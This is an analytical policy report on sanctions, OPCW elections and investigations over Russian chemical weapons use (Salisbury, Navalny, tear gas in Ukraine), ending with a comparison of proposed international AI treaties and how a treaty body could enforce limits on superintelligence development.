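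Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the epibatidine finding of February 2026 "troubling" and said the United States had no reason to dispute it. *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), from the think tank FDD, argued that this might have started the 60-day period for a new determination. It advised Congress to press the administration to comply, which was sensible because the same deadline had passed in 2020 without a determination.

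### The European Union's sanctions list

In October 2018 the EU created a sanctions regime for chemical weapons used anywhere in the world. According to EU Reporter's *EU sanctions against chemical weapons renewed for one year* (2021), the EU can list people and organisations directly responsible for developing or using the weapons, and those who give financial, technical or material support. Listing freezes their assets in the EU and forbids Europeans to give them money. Listed people also cannot travel to the EU.

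All the member states have to agree to each listing, so any government can use its veto to bargain over something else. In 2025, for example, Slovakia held up a separate package of sanctions on Russia while it sought concessions on energy, according to Charter97, a Belarusian news site.

The EU made its first listings in January 2019, covering nine people and the Syrian agency behind Assad's chemical weapons. Four of the nine were Russians listed over the Salisbury poisoning: the head of the GRU, his deputy and the two officers who had travelled there. In October 2020, eight weeks after Navalny fell ill, the EU added six senior Russian officials, including the director of the FSB, and the state chemical institute GosNIIOKhT.

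In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russian scientists over the epibatidine finding. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2026) bases the sanctions on their research on the toxin. Four work at the Signal Scientific Centre, a state institute, and the EU says they published articles on how to make epibatidine. Another wrote two papers on its clinical applications and testing. In each case the EU concluded that the person was "therefore" involved in developing a chemical weapon.

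That inference is weak by itself. Chemists in several countries have studied epibatidine as a possible painkiller, and scientists developing a secret weapon have good reason not to publish. The EU's case is stronger against the scientists with careers in Russia's military chemical defence organisations, but the EU did not accuse any of the six of poisoning Navalny.

In June the EU sanctioned 15 individuals and one organisation over Navalny's poisoning and death. The individuals included judges, prosecutors, FSB officers and medical staff, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted* (2026).

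By October 2026 the EU's chemical weapons sanctions list had 31 people and six organisations on it (The Brussels Times, *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031*, 2026). EU ministers extended the sanctions regime to 2031 but the individual listings only to October 2027, so a single government could still block their renewal. Nine countries outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, said they would follow the extension (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions*, 2026).

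### British sanctions and the French-led partnership

Since leaving the EU, Britain has run its own chemical weapons sanctions. A minister can sanction someone on "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement, according to the British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026). This takes less evidence than the IIT needs to name an attacker in Syria, because the IIT must have reasonable grounds to believe, rather than suspect, that the attacker was responsible.

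On 4 December 2025, the day the Sturgess inquiry reported, Britain imposed sanctions on the whole of the GRU and on 11 individuals. Eight were cyber officers, and Britain blamed their organisation for hacking Yulia Skripal five years before the poisoning. The other three had run hostile operations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency*, ministers said the inquiry had found that Putin "personally ordered" the activity in Salisbury. Hughes, the inquiry's chair, had concluded that Putin authorised it, a slightly different claim.

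Britain froze the assets of the entire GRU, but the intelligence service is unlikely to keep much money there under its own name. The freeze also came seven years and nine months after the attack.

Britain responded to the epibatidine finding on 6 July 2026, the day before a session of the OPCW's Council, by sanctioning seven people and two institutes. The institutes were the Signal Scientific Centre and a military medical institute, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*. One of the seven people had co-written a paper on testing epibatidine, and two others had researched Novichoks. None of them was among the six scientists the EU listed that month. Britain mainly sanctioned directors and department heads, while most of the EU's additions were more junior researchers.

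In January 2018, France brought together a group of states called the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons. Its members make a political commitment to put pressure on those responsible for chemical attacks, but the partnership cannot impose sanctions itself. It had 38 members by the end of 2018 and has hardly grown since. The French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026) lists 40 states and the EU. Only five of the 40 states are African, and only one, Peru, is Latin American.

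In their March 2026 statement, the members promised to cooperate with criminal investigations and welcomed the IIT's report on Kafr Zeita. They did not mention Russia or epibatidine, although five of them had announced the finding less than a month earlier.

### Speed, size and targets

The table compares the main measures against Russia with the two that the OPCW's Conference took against Syria. The times for Syria run from the first attack at Ltamenah.

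| Measure | Time after the attack | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|
| British expulsions (Salisbury) | 10 days | 23 diplomats |
| Allied expulsions (Salisbury) | 22 days | About 130 diplomats and officials |
| First US sanctions (Salisbury) | Nearly 6 months | Aid, credit and exports, with many exemptions |
| EU listings (Salisbury) | Over 10 months | Four GRU officers |
| Further US sanctions (Salisbury) | 17 months | State borrowing, some exports |
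| EU listings (Navalny, 2020) | 8 weeks | Six officials, one institute |
| First US sanctions (Navalny, 2020) | Over 6 months | Arms and other exports, officials, institutes |
| EU and British listings (epibatidine) | Over 2 years | 13 scientists and managers, two institutes |
| OPCW suspension of Syria | 4 years, 1 month | Syria's vote and right to hold office |
| OPCW export recommendation on Syria | 6 years, 8 months | Trade, if governments chose to restrict it |

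A government acting alone could move fastest but did not always do so. Although the EU needed unanimity, it sanctioned people over Navalny well before the United States did. For epibatidine, most of the delay was in obtaining and testing the samples, since the EU and Britain acted within five months of the announcement.

The American limits on state borrowing were the only measures aimed at Russia's public finances, and they could harm a government much more than losing its vote at the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW cannot bar an individual from travelling or freeze a bank account.

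About 28 countries expelled Russians in 2018, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. That made it easier for Russia to present the penalties as a Western campaign, and it left other countries free to deal with Russia as before. The OPCW's suspension of Syria had broader support, with 87 states voting for it.

### Whether the penalties deterred Russia

There is little sign that the penalties imposed since 2018 have deterred further attacks. Navalny was first poisoned a year after the United States restricted Russian borrowing over Salisbury. If the five European governments are right about epibatidine, Russia killed him after another round of sanctions. Russian forces have also used chemicals in Ukraine, for which the EU and Britain have sanctioned military bodies and commanders (Defence Industry Europe's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian military entities over use of chemical weapons*;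 Ukrinform's *UK imposes new sanctions on Russia over use of chemical weapons*). Dawn Sturgess's death is not evidence either way, because the attackers had left the bottle behind before any government imposed a penalty.

These events show that the penalties did not stop Russia altogether, but not how many attacks it would have carried out without them. Navalny was in Russia both times he was poisoned, and no government has publicly blamed Russia for another nerve agent attack on foreign soil since Salisbury. The expulsions may have persuaded Russian officials that using such a weapon in a NATO country was not worth the response it would bring.

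But Navalny may have been poisoned in Russia because he lived there. Russia also went on killing people abroad by other means. In August 2019 a gunman shot a Chechen exile dead in a Berlin park, and a German court later found that the Russian state had ordered the murder. At most, the penalties seem to have changed Russia's choice of weapon, and even that is a guess with so few cases.

There is better evidence that the penalties were light. The United States exempted much of the trade that its law would have cut off, and European governments protected their energy interests. Construction of Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline to Germany, resumed at the end of 2020, months after Navalny's first poisoning, and finished in September 2021. In May 2021, between its two sets of sanctions over Navalny, the Biden administration waived sanctions on the company behind the pipeline. Germany suspended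 the project only in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Russian official could reasonably have concluded that a poisoning would not endanger Russia's most valuable business with Europe.

Since the invasion, new chemical weapons sanctions have added even less. The United States has already blocked the Russian central bank's reserves under its jurisdiction, and Britain has sanctioned more than 3,400 people and organisations over the war, so the nine names added in July 2026 can't have changed much in Moscow.

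The American law also gives Russia little reason to change its behaviour. To have the sanctions lifted, Russia would have to accept checks on its conduct and compensate the victims of attacks it denies carrying out. Assad faced a similar choice over Syria's voting rights and accepted the penalty.

FDD blames the lack of deterrence on impunity at the OPCW, and wants members to suspend Russia's rights and adopt collective penalties if Russia refuses an investigation. FDD overstates the record when it says the OPCW has already found an ongoing Russian chemical weapons programme. A suspension would put many more states on record against Russia, but it is hard to see why losing that vote would deter Russia when limits on its borrowing did not.

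### What else the penalties were for

May said the British expulsions would "fundamentally degrade" Russian intelligence in Britain for years and that Britain would stop Russia from rebuilding it. She did not justify them mainly as a deterrent. An intelligence officer with a diplomatic passport can meet sources without risking prison, and a replacement needs time to build the same contacts. Expelling 23 such officers at once would have disrupted that work even if Russia considered the loss acceptable and was not deterred.

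It is harder to judge how long the disruption lasted. Russia's own expulsions would have removed some Western intelligence officers from Moscow. By December 2025 the British government was accusing the GRU of cyberattacks and sabotage across Europe, including a plot against Ukrainian supermarkets, and of recruiting criminals for its operations. The GRU may be hiring criminals partly because it lost trained officers, in which case the expulsions made Russian operations clumsier without ending them.

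Sanctions on laboratories can also do some practical good. As SIPRI noted, the Convention's verification system was built to find large military programmes, and a small, well-hidden one could escape it. But an institute that makes poisons for assassinations still needs instruments and ingredients, and once it is listed, foreign suppliers are warned not to sell to it. The EU noted, for instance, that one of the epibatidine researchers was also paid by an institute that had bought materials usable in chemical weapons. Russia can look for other suppliers, but it may have to pay more and wait longer.

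## Why Russia has lost elections but not rights

OPCW members have kept Russia off the Executive Council but have not suspended any of its rights. In November 2023 Russia failed to win a seat for the first time, according to AFP's *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It has lost every election since, most recently on 24 November 2026.

Eastern Europe has five Council seats, and two or three of them come up for election each year. If the region's countries agree on a list of candidates, there is no contest. Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW explains in *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW* that the countries could not agree in 2025, so all OPCW members voted. The vote counts below come from Ukrainska Pravda (2024), Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), TASS's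 *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and, for 2026, Ukraine's foreign ministry.

| Election | Winners | Russia's result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Last of four candidates |
| November 2024 | Czech Republic (128 votes), North Macedonia (86) | 56 votes |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 votes |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 votes |

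### What Russia lost with its seat

A vote counts for much more in the Council than in the Conference, because 14 Council members can block a substantive decision. Russia used its seat in 2020 to vote against the 90-day request to Syria. The Convention bars an accused state from Council decisions on challenge inspections but not from decisions on penalties, so with a seat Russia could also vote on penalties against itself.

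Losing an election is not a legal penalty, so states can vote against a candidate without proving a violation, setting a deadline or giving a reason. Russia still votes in the Conference and can stand for the Council again every year. It can also speak at Council meetings, as its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, did in July 2026.

Syria lost its vote in the Conference and its right to stand for the Council. Russia has kept both rights, but the right to stand is worth little to a country that loses every time, so the practical effect of its defeats is closer to a suspension than its formal rights suggest. The defeats are a weaker way to change Russia's behaviour than a suspension, though, because members have not told Russia what it would have to do to win again.

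Members had other reasons to vote against Russia. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, attributed the 2023 result to both the invasion of Ukraine and violations of the Convention. The OPCW did not confirm tear gas at the Ukrainian front until a year later, so those findings cannot explain the first defeat, though they may have contributed to the later ones. Ukraine's foreign ministry said a grenade and soil samples from the front were a crucial argument in the 2024 election.

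TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* reports that Tarabrin called the 2024 defeat evidence of a crisis in the organisation. After the 2026 vote, he complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. He also called the ballot unfair because Russia and its supporters had to vote for Russia's opponents.

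The numbers partly support him. The three candidates received 274 votes in all, which fits 137 states voting for two candidates each. If each state had voted for only one and Russia had kept its 46 votes, it would have finished in the top two, because the other 91 states could not have given both rivals 46 votes. But letting states vote for as many candidates as there are seats is a normal way to fill several seats at once, and the UN General Assembly does it too.

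He has a better argument in the Convention. As a rule, one of Eastern Europe's five seats goes to the country with the largest chemical industry, which is very probably Russia. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but the drafters probably didn't expect one to last four elections.

### Tear gas in the trenches

Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their shelters, so that they are easier to kill. In a July 2025 statement published by the OPCW, Ukraine's delegation described a video from a Telegram channel that it linked to a Russian special forces unit. In the video, a drone drops what looks like a gas grenade, Ukrainian soldiers leave their shelter for another dugout, and a second drone attacks with explosives. The caption presents this as a deliberate method. If the channel is genuine, the video is strong evidence because it comes from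 the Russian side.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 9,905 cases of Russian forces using munitions with hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and June 2025, and 2,591 soldiers sought medical care. By March 2026 the number of cases had passed 12,500, according to a later Ukrainian statement on the OPCW website.

These totals are mostly reports from the field, not counts of proven attacks. By July 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors had received information about more than 6,000 possible cases and had verified 72. The others may be real, since investigators can't safely reach most front-line positions.

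Tear gas is a riot control agent, a chemical that briefly irritates the eyes and airways. The Convention allows its use in policing but bans it in war, which can look odd because armies may use far deadlier bullets and artillery shells.

One reason for the difference is that a crowd in a street can usually walk away from the gas, while a soldier who leaves a dugout to escape it may be shot or bombed. Police without tear gas might also use more violent means. In war, soldiers cannot be sure that a cloud is only tear gas, so their commanders might respond with something worse.

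Tear gas can also kill by itself in a confined space. Crowley and Dando (2025), in *Development and use of riot control agents*, warn that it can poison or suffocate people who cannot get away quickly, causing serious injury or death. They add that police have often misused it too, including in prisons.

### What the OPCW confirmed in its three reports

Ukraine invited the OPCW to make technical assistance visits, as Britain and Germany had done after the poisonings. The results appeared in three reports, which Ukraine asked the OPCW to publish in full.

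The first report, from the OPCW (2024), covered an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Border guards heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look noticed a sharp smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the grenade and the soil beside it.

In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported on three more incidents, all in October 2024, and four more grenades, each containing CS or related chemicals. The team was careful about what evidence it accepted. For example, it would not confirm the date of one witness's photograph, because he had copied the file to another device and the team could not check the original data.

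The third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) of 20 June, covers an incident on 28 February 2025. Soldiers near the village of Mariivka shot down a drone about 30 metres from their position and found two grenades with it. Both grenades contained CS, and the drone's frame had slight traces of it. One soldier said he had intercepted the drone's video signal and recognised the power lines that cross the Dnieper between his post and the nuclear plant on the Russian-held far bank.

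In all, the OPCW confirmed tear gas in seven grenades from five incidents, all in one district. Ukrainian investigators, not OPCW experts, collected the samples at the front, and did so on video. The OPCW checked the investigators' seals, records and files, interviewed witnesses, and concluded that the samples came from beside Ukrainian positions on the front line.

The OPCW did not say who had dropped the grenades. Its reports refer only to "opposing troops". The Secretariat later told the Council that its task was "never to look at where the grenades came from", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) is therefore wrong to say that the OPCW confirmed Russian use.

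It is still reasonable to infer that Russia was responsible, because drones carried the grenades to Ukrainian trenches. The grenades' Cyrillic markings begin with 862, which Ukraine identifies as a Russian factory's code. Someone could plant a captured grenade, but faking the February 2025 case would also have required a drone with traces of CS and several soldiers willing to tell OPCW interviewers the same false story.

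### Chloropicrin and Russia's accusations against Ukraine

The United States has accused Russia of using a more dangerous chemical, chloropicrin, which attacks the lungs. Armies used it in the First World War, and farmers have used it to treat soil. FDD reports that in December 2024 the US based its finding on a government laboratory's analysis of a filter from a Ukrainian gas mask.

Chloropicrin is listed in one of the Convention's schedules, and the Convention's definition of a riot control agent excludes scheduled chemicals, so Russia could not defend its use as tear gas. But the OPCW has not confirmed any chloropicrin in Ukraine, and one filter is weak evidence of a pattern. In another statement on the OPCW website, from October 2025, Ukraine said that its own laboratories had found residues in 2024. It explained that the chemical is hard to trace because it evaporates and breaks down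 quickly in the open.

Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its foreign ministry had sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject by October 2026, according to a headline in RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Ukraine calls the accusations unfounded and says its forces do not use tear gas grenades against Russian troops. Before the laboratory results, the OPCW had called both countries' accusations "insufficiently substantiated" (quoted in RNZ, 2025).

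Russia has now also asked for a technical assistance visit. A Russian diplomat told Sputnik in November 2026 that talks were under way, and Izvestia reported that Russia expected the experts in 2027. A visit would be useful because nobody independent has yet tested Russia's samples. But as with the visits to Ukraine, the experts could confirm the presence of a chemical but not who had used it.

### Ukraine's request for an investigation

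On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General to take steps towards an "independent and impartial" mechanism for alleged chemical attacks on its territory. It wanted investigators to review the existing findings, collect more evidence and identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors. Ukraine based the request on the 2018 decision's paragraph on universal attribution (paragraph 19).

The European Union (2025) called for "timely attribution" and said it expected the Secretariat to take the necessary steps. Twelve other countries, including Ukraine, joined its statement. Crowley and Dando went further and urged members to send a fact-finding mission to Ukraine, then set up an identification team like the one for Syria.

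Russia's mission said that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis, TASS reported. In September 2026, according to Sputnik, a Russian diplomat said that Russia and China agreed that the OPCW's attribution mechanism was illegal.

The more immediate obstacle was the Director-General's narrow reading of that paragraph, which meant that members would have to make a new decision to create a mechanism for Ukraine. No such decision has been announced.

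Ukraine has meanwhile run its own investigation, with technical help from the Secretariat. At the Conference in November 2026 it presented a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Tarabrin said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

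The OPCW approved how Ukraine handled the evidence, but the conclusion about Russian troops is Ukraine's own. Governments that already distrust Ukraine have little reason to accept an accusation from one side in a war, however good the laboratory work is.

### Why there is no Article XII case against Russia

In July 2025, FDD proposed that the United States lead an effort in the Council to give Russia 90 days to show compliance or face suspension, as members had done with Syria. The table compares the Russian and Syrian cases.

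| | Syria in 2020–21 | Russia over Ukraine in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW finding on the user | Syrian air force, for three attacks | None |
| Chemicals the OPCW confirmed | Sarin and chlorine | Tear gas |
| Access for investigators | Syria refused it | Ukraine invites them, but the front is dangerous |
| Mandate to name the attacker | Yes, since 2018 | No |
| Support in votes | 29 in the Council, 87 to 15 in the Conference | No vote on a penalty |
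| Main defenders | Russia, China and Iran | Russia itself, with China's support on attribution |

Several obstacles to suspending Russia's rights are on record. The OPCW has not named Russia as the user of chemical weapons, its staff have no mandate to investigate who used them, and a suspension would have to get through the Council first.

Article XII does not require a report from an identification team naming the attacker before member states can suspend Russia's rights. But France's draft against Syria relied on such a report, and without one, sponsors of a draft against Russia would be asking other governments to trust Ukrainian or American evidence.

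Access is less of a problem than it was in Syria or after Navalny's poisoning. The grenades, drones and witnesses are on Ukrainian-held territory, and Ukraine wants investigators to have access to them. With a mandate, an OPCW team would probably have a good chance of identifying the user, at least for the best-documented attacks.

Governments have said little in public about why they have not proposed a penalty, so the other explanations are inferences. The most convincing is that they doubt they have the votes. The Western and Eastern European groups together have 15 Council seats. Even if all 15 voted to penalise Russia, the sponsors would need 13 of the other 26 members, from Africa, Asia and Latin America, to reach the required 28. Many of those governments have stayed neutral in the war, and abstaining on a penalty has the same effect as voting against it.

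A suspension might be easier to pass in the Conference, but the election results do not settle whether it would succeed. If all 46 states that supported Russia in 2026 voted against a suspension, it would need 92 votes in favour, more than the 87 that Syria's received. If half of them abstained instead, 46 votes in favour would be enough. That looks reachable, since Ukraine cites a joint statement by 59 countries from November 2024. But a state can vote for Poland in an election without accusing Russia of anything, and some of the 117 that did so would probably abstain on a penalty.

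Russia is also much more important than Syria. It sells oil, grain, fertiliser and weapons to many OPCW members, and some will not want to damage that trade over a dispute about tear gas. They may also consider tear gas against soldiers less serious than sarin against a town. If the Conference referred the case to the UN, Russia could veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

Trying to suspend Russia's rights also carries risks for the states that support it. If the vote failed, Russia could present the result as proof of its innocence. If it succeeded, Russia might withdraw from the Convention, which any member can do with 90 days' notice, and OPCW inspectors would then lose access to its chemical plants. In return, a suspension would only take away Russia's vote in the Conference and its right to stand in elections, which it has been losing anyway.

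These reasons apply less to collective measures such as export limits, which do not have to go through the Council. The ban on tear gas in war is also among the Convention's basic prohibitions. But the governments most likely to follow a recommendation for such measures already restrict trade with Russia, so it would do little beyond putting more states on record.

### The unpaid contributions of 2026

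Any new investigation would also need money. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference on 23 November that members still owed about €20 million in contributions for the year, nearly a quarter of the budget. RIA Novosti quotes her as saying she had ordered every part of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December, to take stock and revise the plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) also reported a risk that operations would stop from 1 January.

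*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the United States, not Russia, owes most of the missing money. In an email to staff, Dallafior wrote that the organisation's "largest payer" had not yet paid its 2026 contribution in full. The OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, which the new government had only recently disclosed.

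The shortfall followed wider American cuts. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported limits on US funding for two international agencies, though the State Department had said that both served American security. Koblentz wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The United States faces no automatic penalty yet, because that requires two full years of arrears. It had supported attribution, but its late payments have disrupted the OPCW's work more than opponents of attribution did when they tried to vote down the budget in 2018.

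## Could an AI treaty body impose costs itself?

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and some borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW when its members voted for attribution in 2018.

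### A draft treaty that copies the OPCW

The proposal modelled most closely on the OPCW is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with anything like today's methods. The draft would ban its development and set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, a structure and names taken from the OPCW. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

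Article XI of the draft sets out what happens when one government suspects another. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Convention allows. If the doubt remains, the Council can collect documents and order a challenge inspection. If the Council then decides that the state has broken the treaty, it can:

- require more monitoring or restrict the state's AI activities;
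- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

The first two powers go well beyond those of the OPCW, which can penalise a member directly only by taking away its rights in the organisation. But an order to hand over chips works only if the state is willing to obey. If it refuses, the Council has to rely on sanctions and Protective Actions, and governments would have to carry out both.

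The drafters cite Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Convention as their models. Article XIV, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, calls for states to settle disagreements over the Convention's meaning or application by negotiation or other peaceful means, and contains no penalties. The penalties come from Article XII. The drafters' commentary mistakenly credits the OPCW's Executive Council with the power to recommend sanctions when a violation may seriously damage the Convention's purpose, a power that belongs to the Conference. The Council can take a case to the United Nations by itself only if the case is both grave and urgent.

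The mistake matters because the draft gives its Council a power that the Convention reserves for a meeting of all the members. Fifteen governments would vote instead of up to 193. A small council can meet within hours, which is a good reason to want this arrangement, but the OPCW is not evidence that states would accept it.

They might well not. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the new Council, and the other ten members would be elected, but nobody would have a veto. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so eight governments could order the United States or China to give up its chips. The number could be lower, because a meeting needs only ten members and, for at least some decisions, the draft counts only votes cast. If four of the ten abstained, four votes would be a majority. But six members could block any decision by staying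 away, and the accused state could vote on its own case.

### The version led by the United States and China

Two months after the book, MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the four remedies but changes who decides. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. Either country could block a finding against itself or an ally, or a challenge inspection on its own territory. Any member added later would get the same veto.

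This is more realistic about what the two countries would sign, but it would reproduce the veto problem that the Security Council had over Syria. The new body could be effective against a third country that both wanted to stop, though it could do little about the two countries themselves, where companies develop most of the leading AI.

Both drafts try to get around a deadlock by letting states act alone. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, take Protective Actions, which the Council reviews afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate. But in the two-member version, the Council could not find an American strike unjustified unless America agreed.

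MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving states alternatives, including sanctions and asset restrictions. But the agreement's clause on force is legally doubtful, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties. A strike on a country that had never joined the agreement would therefore face much the same objection as the 2018 missile strikes on Syria.

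### Permits and locked chips

Scher and colleagues include a more promising tool elsewhere in their agreement. They measure a training run (the process that creates or improves an AI model) by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse.

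Under this system, a state's training run gets no permit if the inspectors can't agree, so nobody has to prove a violation or win a vote to stop it. At the OPCW, by contrast, a Council that can't agree takes no action against the accused state. The permit system stops only developers who ask for permission, which a government training a model in secret would not do.

Chips that need permission to keep working could let an AI treaty body impose some penalties itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that enforcement could include revoking computing licences, making chips deactivate themselves when they pass a limit, and restricting trade with violators. If the treaty body issued the licences, it could penalise a violator heavily without asking any government to act.

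*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a less hopeful case, in which NATO members and China sign an agreement but cannot switch off each other's chips. Finke expects that the great powers would then have few material reasons to comply, and that the main one would be to avoid damaging their reputations. The OPCW is in a similar position with Russia.

Other campaigners have proposed new agencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists drafts from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Miotti and Wasil's draft would create an organisation for "monitoring, enforcement, and research".

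### Which costs a leading AI power would feel

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that, because the likely violators have plenty of resources, verification and enforcement should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. Most of the measures in the table would fall far short of that standard if used against the United States or China.

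| Cost | Who can impose it | Effect on a leading AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes and office | The body | Small, unless the vote controls something valuable |
| Refusal of a training permit | The body or its inspectors | Large if the state obeys |
| Loss of certification | The body, but others must act on it | Moderate for companies that sell abroad |
| Loss of shared computing or research | The body, if it owns them | Very small |
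| Withholding chip licences | The body, if it holds the keys | Very large |
| Chip export limits | The body recommends, states decide | Large only if the main suppliers take part |
| Sanctions | States | Moderate, with costs for those imposing them |
| Force or sabotage | States | Very large, with a risk of war |

Russia's lost elections at the OPCW suggest that a major power can do without a seat. A vote in an AI body could be worth more, and losing it would hurt, because members might use their votes to decide how large a model their rivals may train. But the more valuable the vote, the harder a leading power would fight for a rule that stops others from taking it away. Under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, neither founding power could lose its vote against its will.

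Certification has more potential. The body could certify that a country's AI developers follow the treaty, and governments could pass laws in advance that admit only certified AI products to their markets. The body's decision would then have an economic effect without another round of votes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works partly this way. It cannot fine a country, but banks become warier of countries on its lists. American and Chinese companies could still sell in their big home markets, so the threat would be strongest if the European Union and other large buyers all passed such laws.

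Cutting off access to shared computing would work as a penalty only against states that need it. A middle-income country might comply to keep its researchers' access to an international data centre, but the leading powers would probably be paying for it. They could put pressure on the body by withholding their funding, and the halt in US funding that Koblentz criticised shows how easily a major contributor can do this.

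Export limits would be a much stronger penalty for AI than they were for chemicals in Syria. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, and only a few companies make the machines that produce them. A country without its own supply of chips could not replace them quickly. But the United States would be one of the governments deciding whether to follow a recommendation to limit exports, so it would hardly be the target. Against China, a recommendation would add little to the American export controls already in place. Taiwan could hurt the United States by withholding chips, but it would be very unlikely to try because it relies on American support for its defence.

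Governments have their most direct power over companies on their own territory. In June 2026, the US government took two of the country's most capable AI models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). No proposed treaty body could have done that by itself. A treaty could oblige governments to use such powers, and Scher and colleagues would require each party to punish researchers who break the rules. These obligations would help against a reckless company, but not against a government that had ordered the violation itself, as Assad's did with chemical weapons.

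A threat of force is even less credible against a leading power, because a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The United States struck Syria twice over chemical weapons, but no government used military force against Russia over the Salisbury poisoning.

Treaties between two powers also rely on the threat that if one side breaks the terms, the other may stop complying too. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. AMC Insights (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which lasted 13 years, with the OPCW's international inspectors. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. The threat that its main rival would resume training larger models would certainly matter to a leading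 AI power, but carrying it out would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. This threat barely exists at the OPCW, because no member wanted to respond to Assad's sarin attacks by using sarin itself.

### How abstentions decide the outcome

If members have to vote on a penalty, the treaty must specify how to count abstentions. The OPCW's Conference ignores them, and this decided all three of its main votes on chemical attacks.

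| Decision | For, against, abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of members voting or abstaining | Votes needed if abstentions had counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 2018 | 82, 24, 26 | 77% | 62% | 88 |
| Suspension of Syria, 2021 | 87, 15, 34 | 85% | 64% | 91 |
| Export limits, 2023 | 69, 10, 45 | 87% | 56% | 83 |

The 2023 decision had the fewest supporters of the three, even though the share of votes cast in favour rose each time. Its percentage was high because only ten states voted no, while 45 abstained. None of the three decisions would have passed if abstentions had counted as votes cast, and a rule requiring two thirds of all 193 members would have required 129 votes in favour.

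Suppose an AI treaty has 40 members, and 22 vote to penalise a violator, eight vote against and ten abstain. If the treaty requires two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, the penalty needs 20 votes and passes. If it requires two thirds of all members, the penalty needs 27 votes and fails. Governments can abstain to avoid taking sides under either rule, but under the second an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the penalty.

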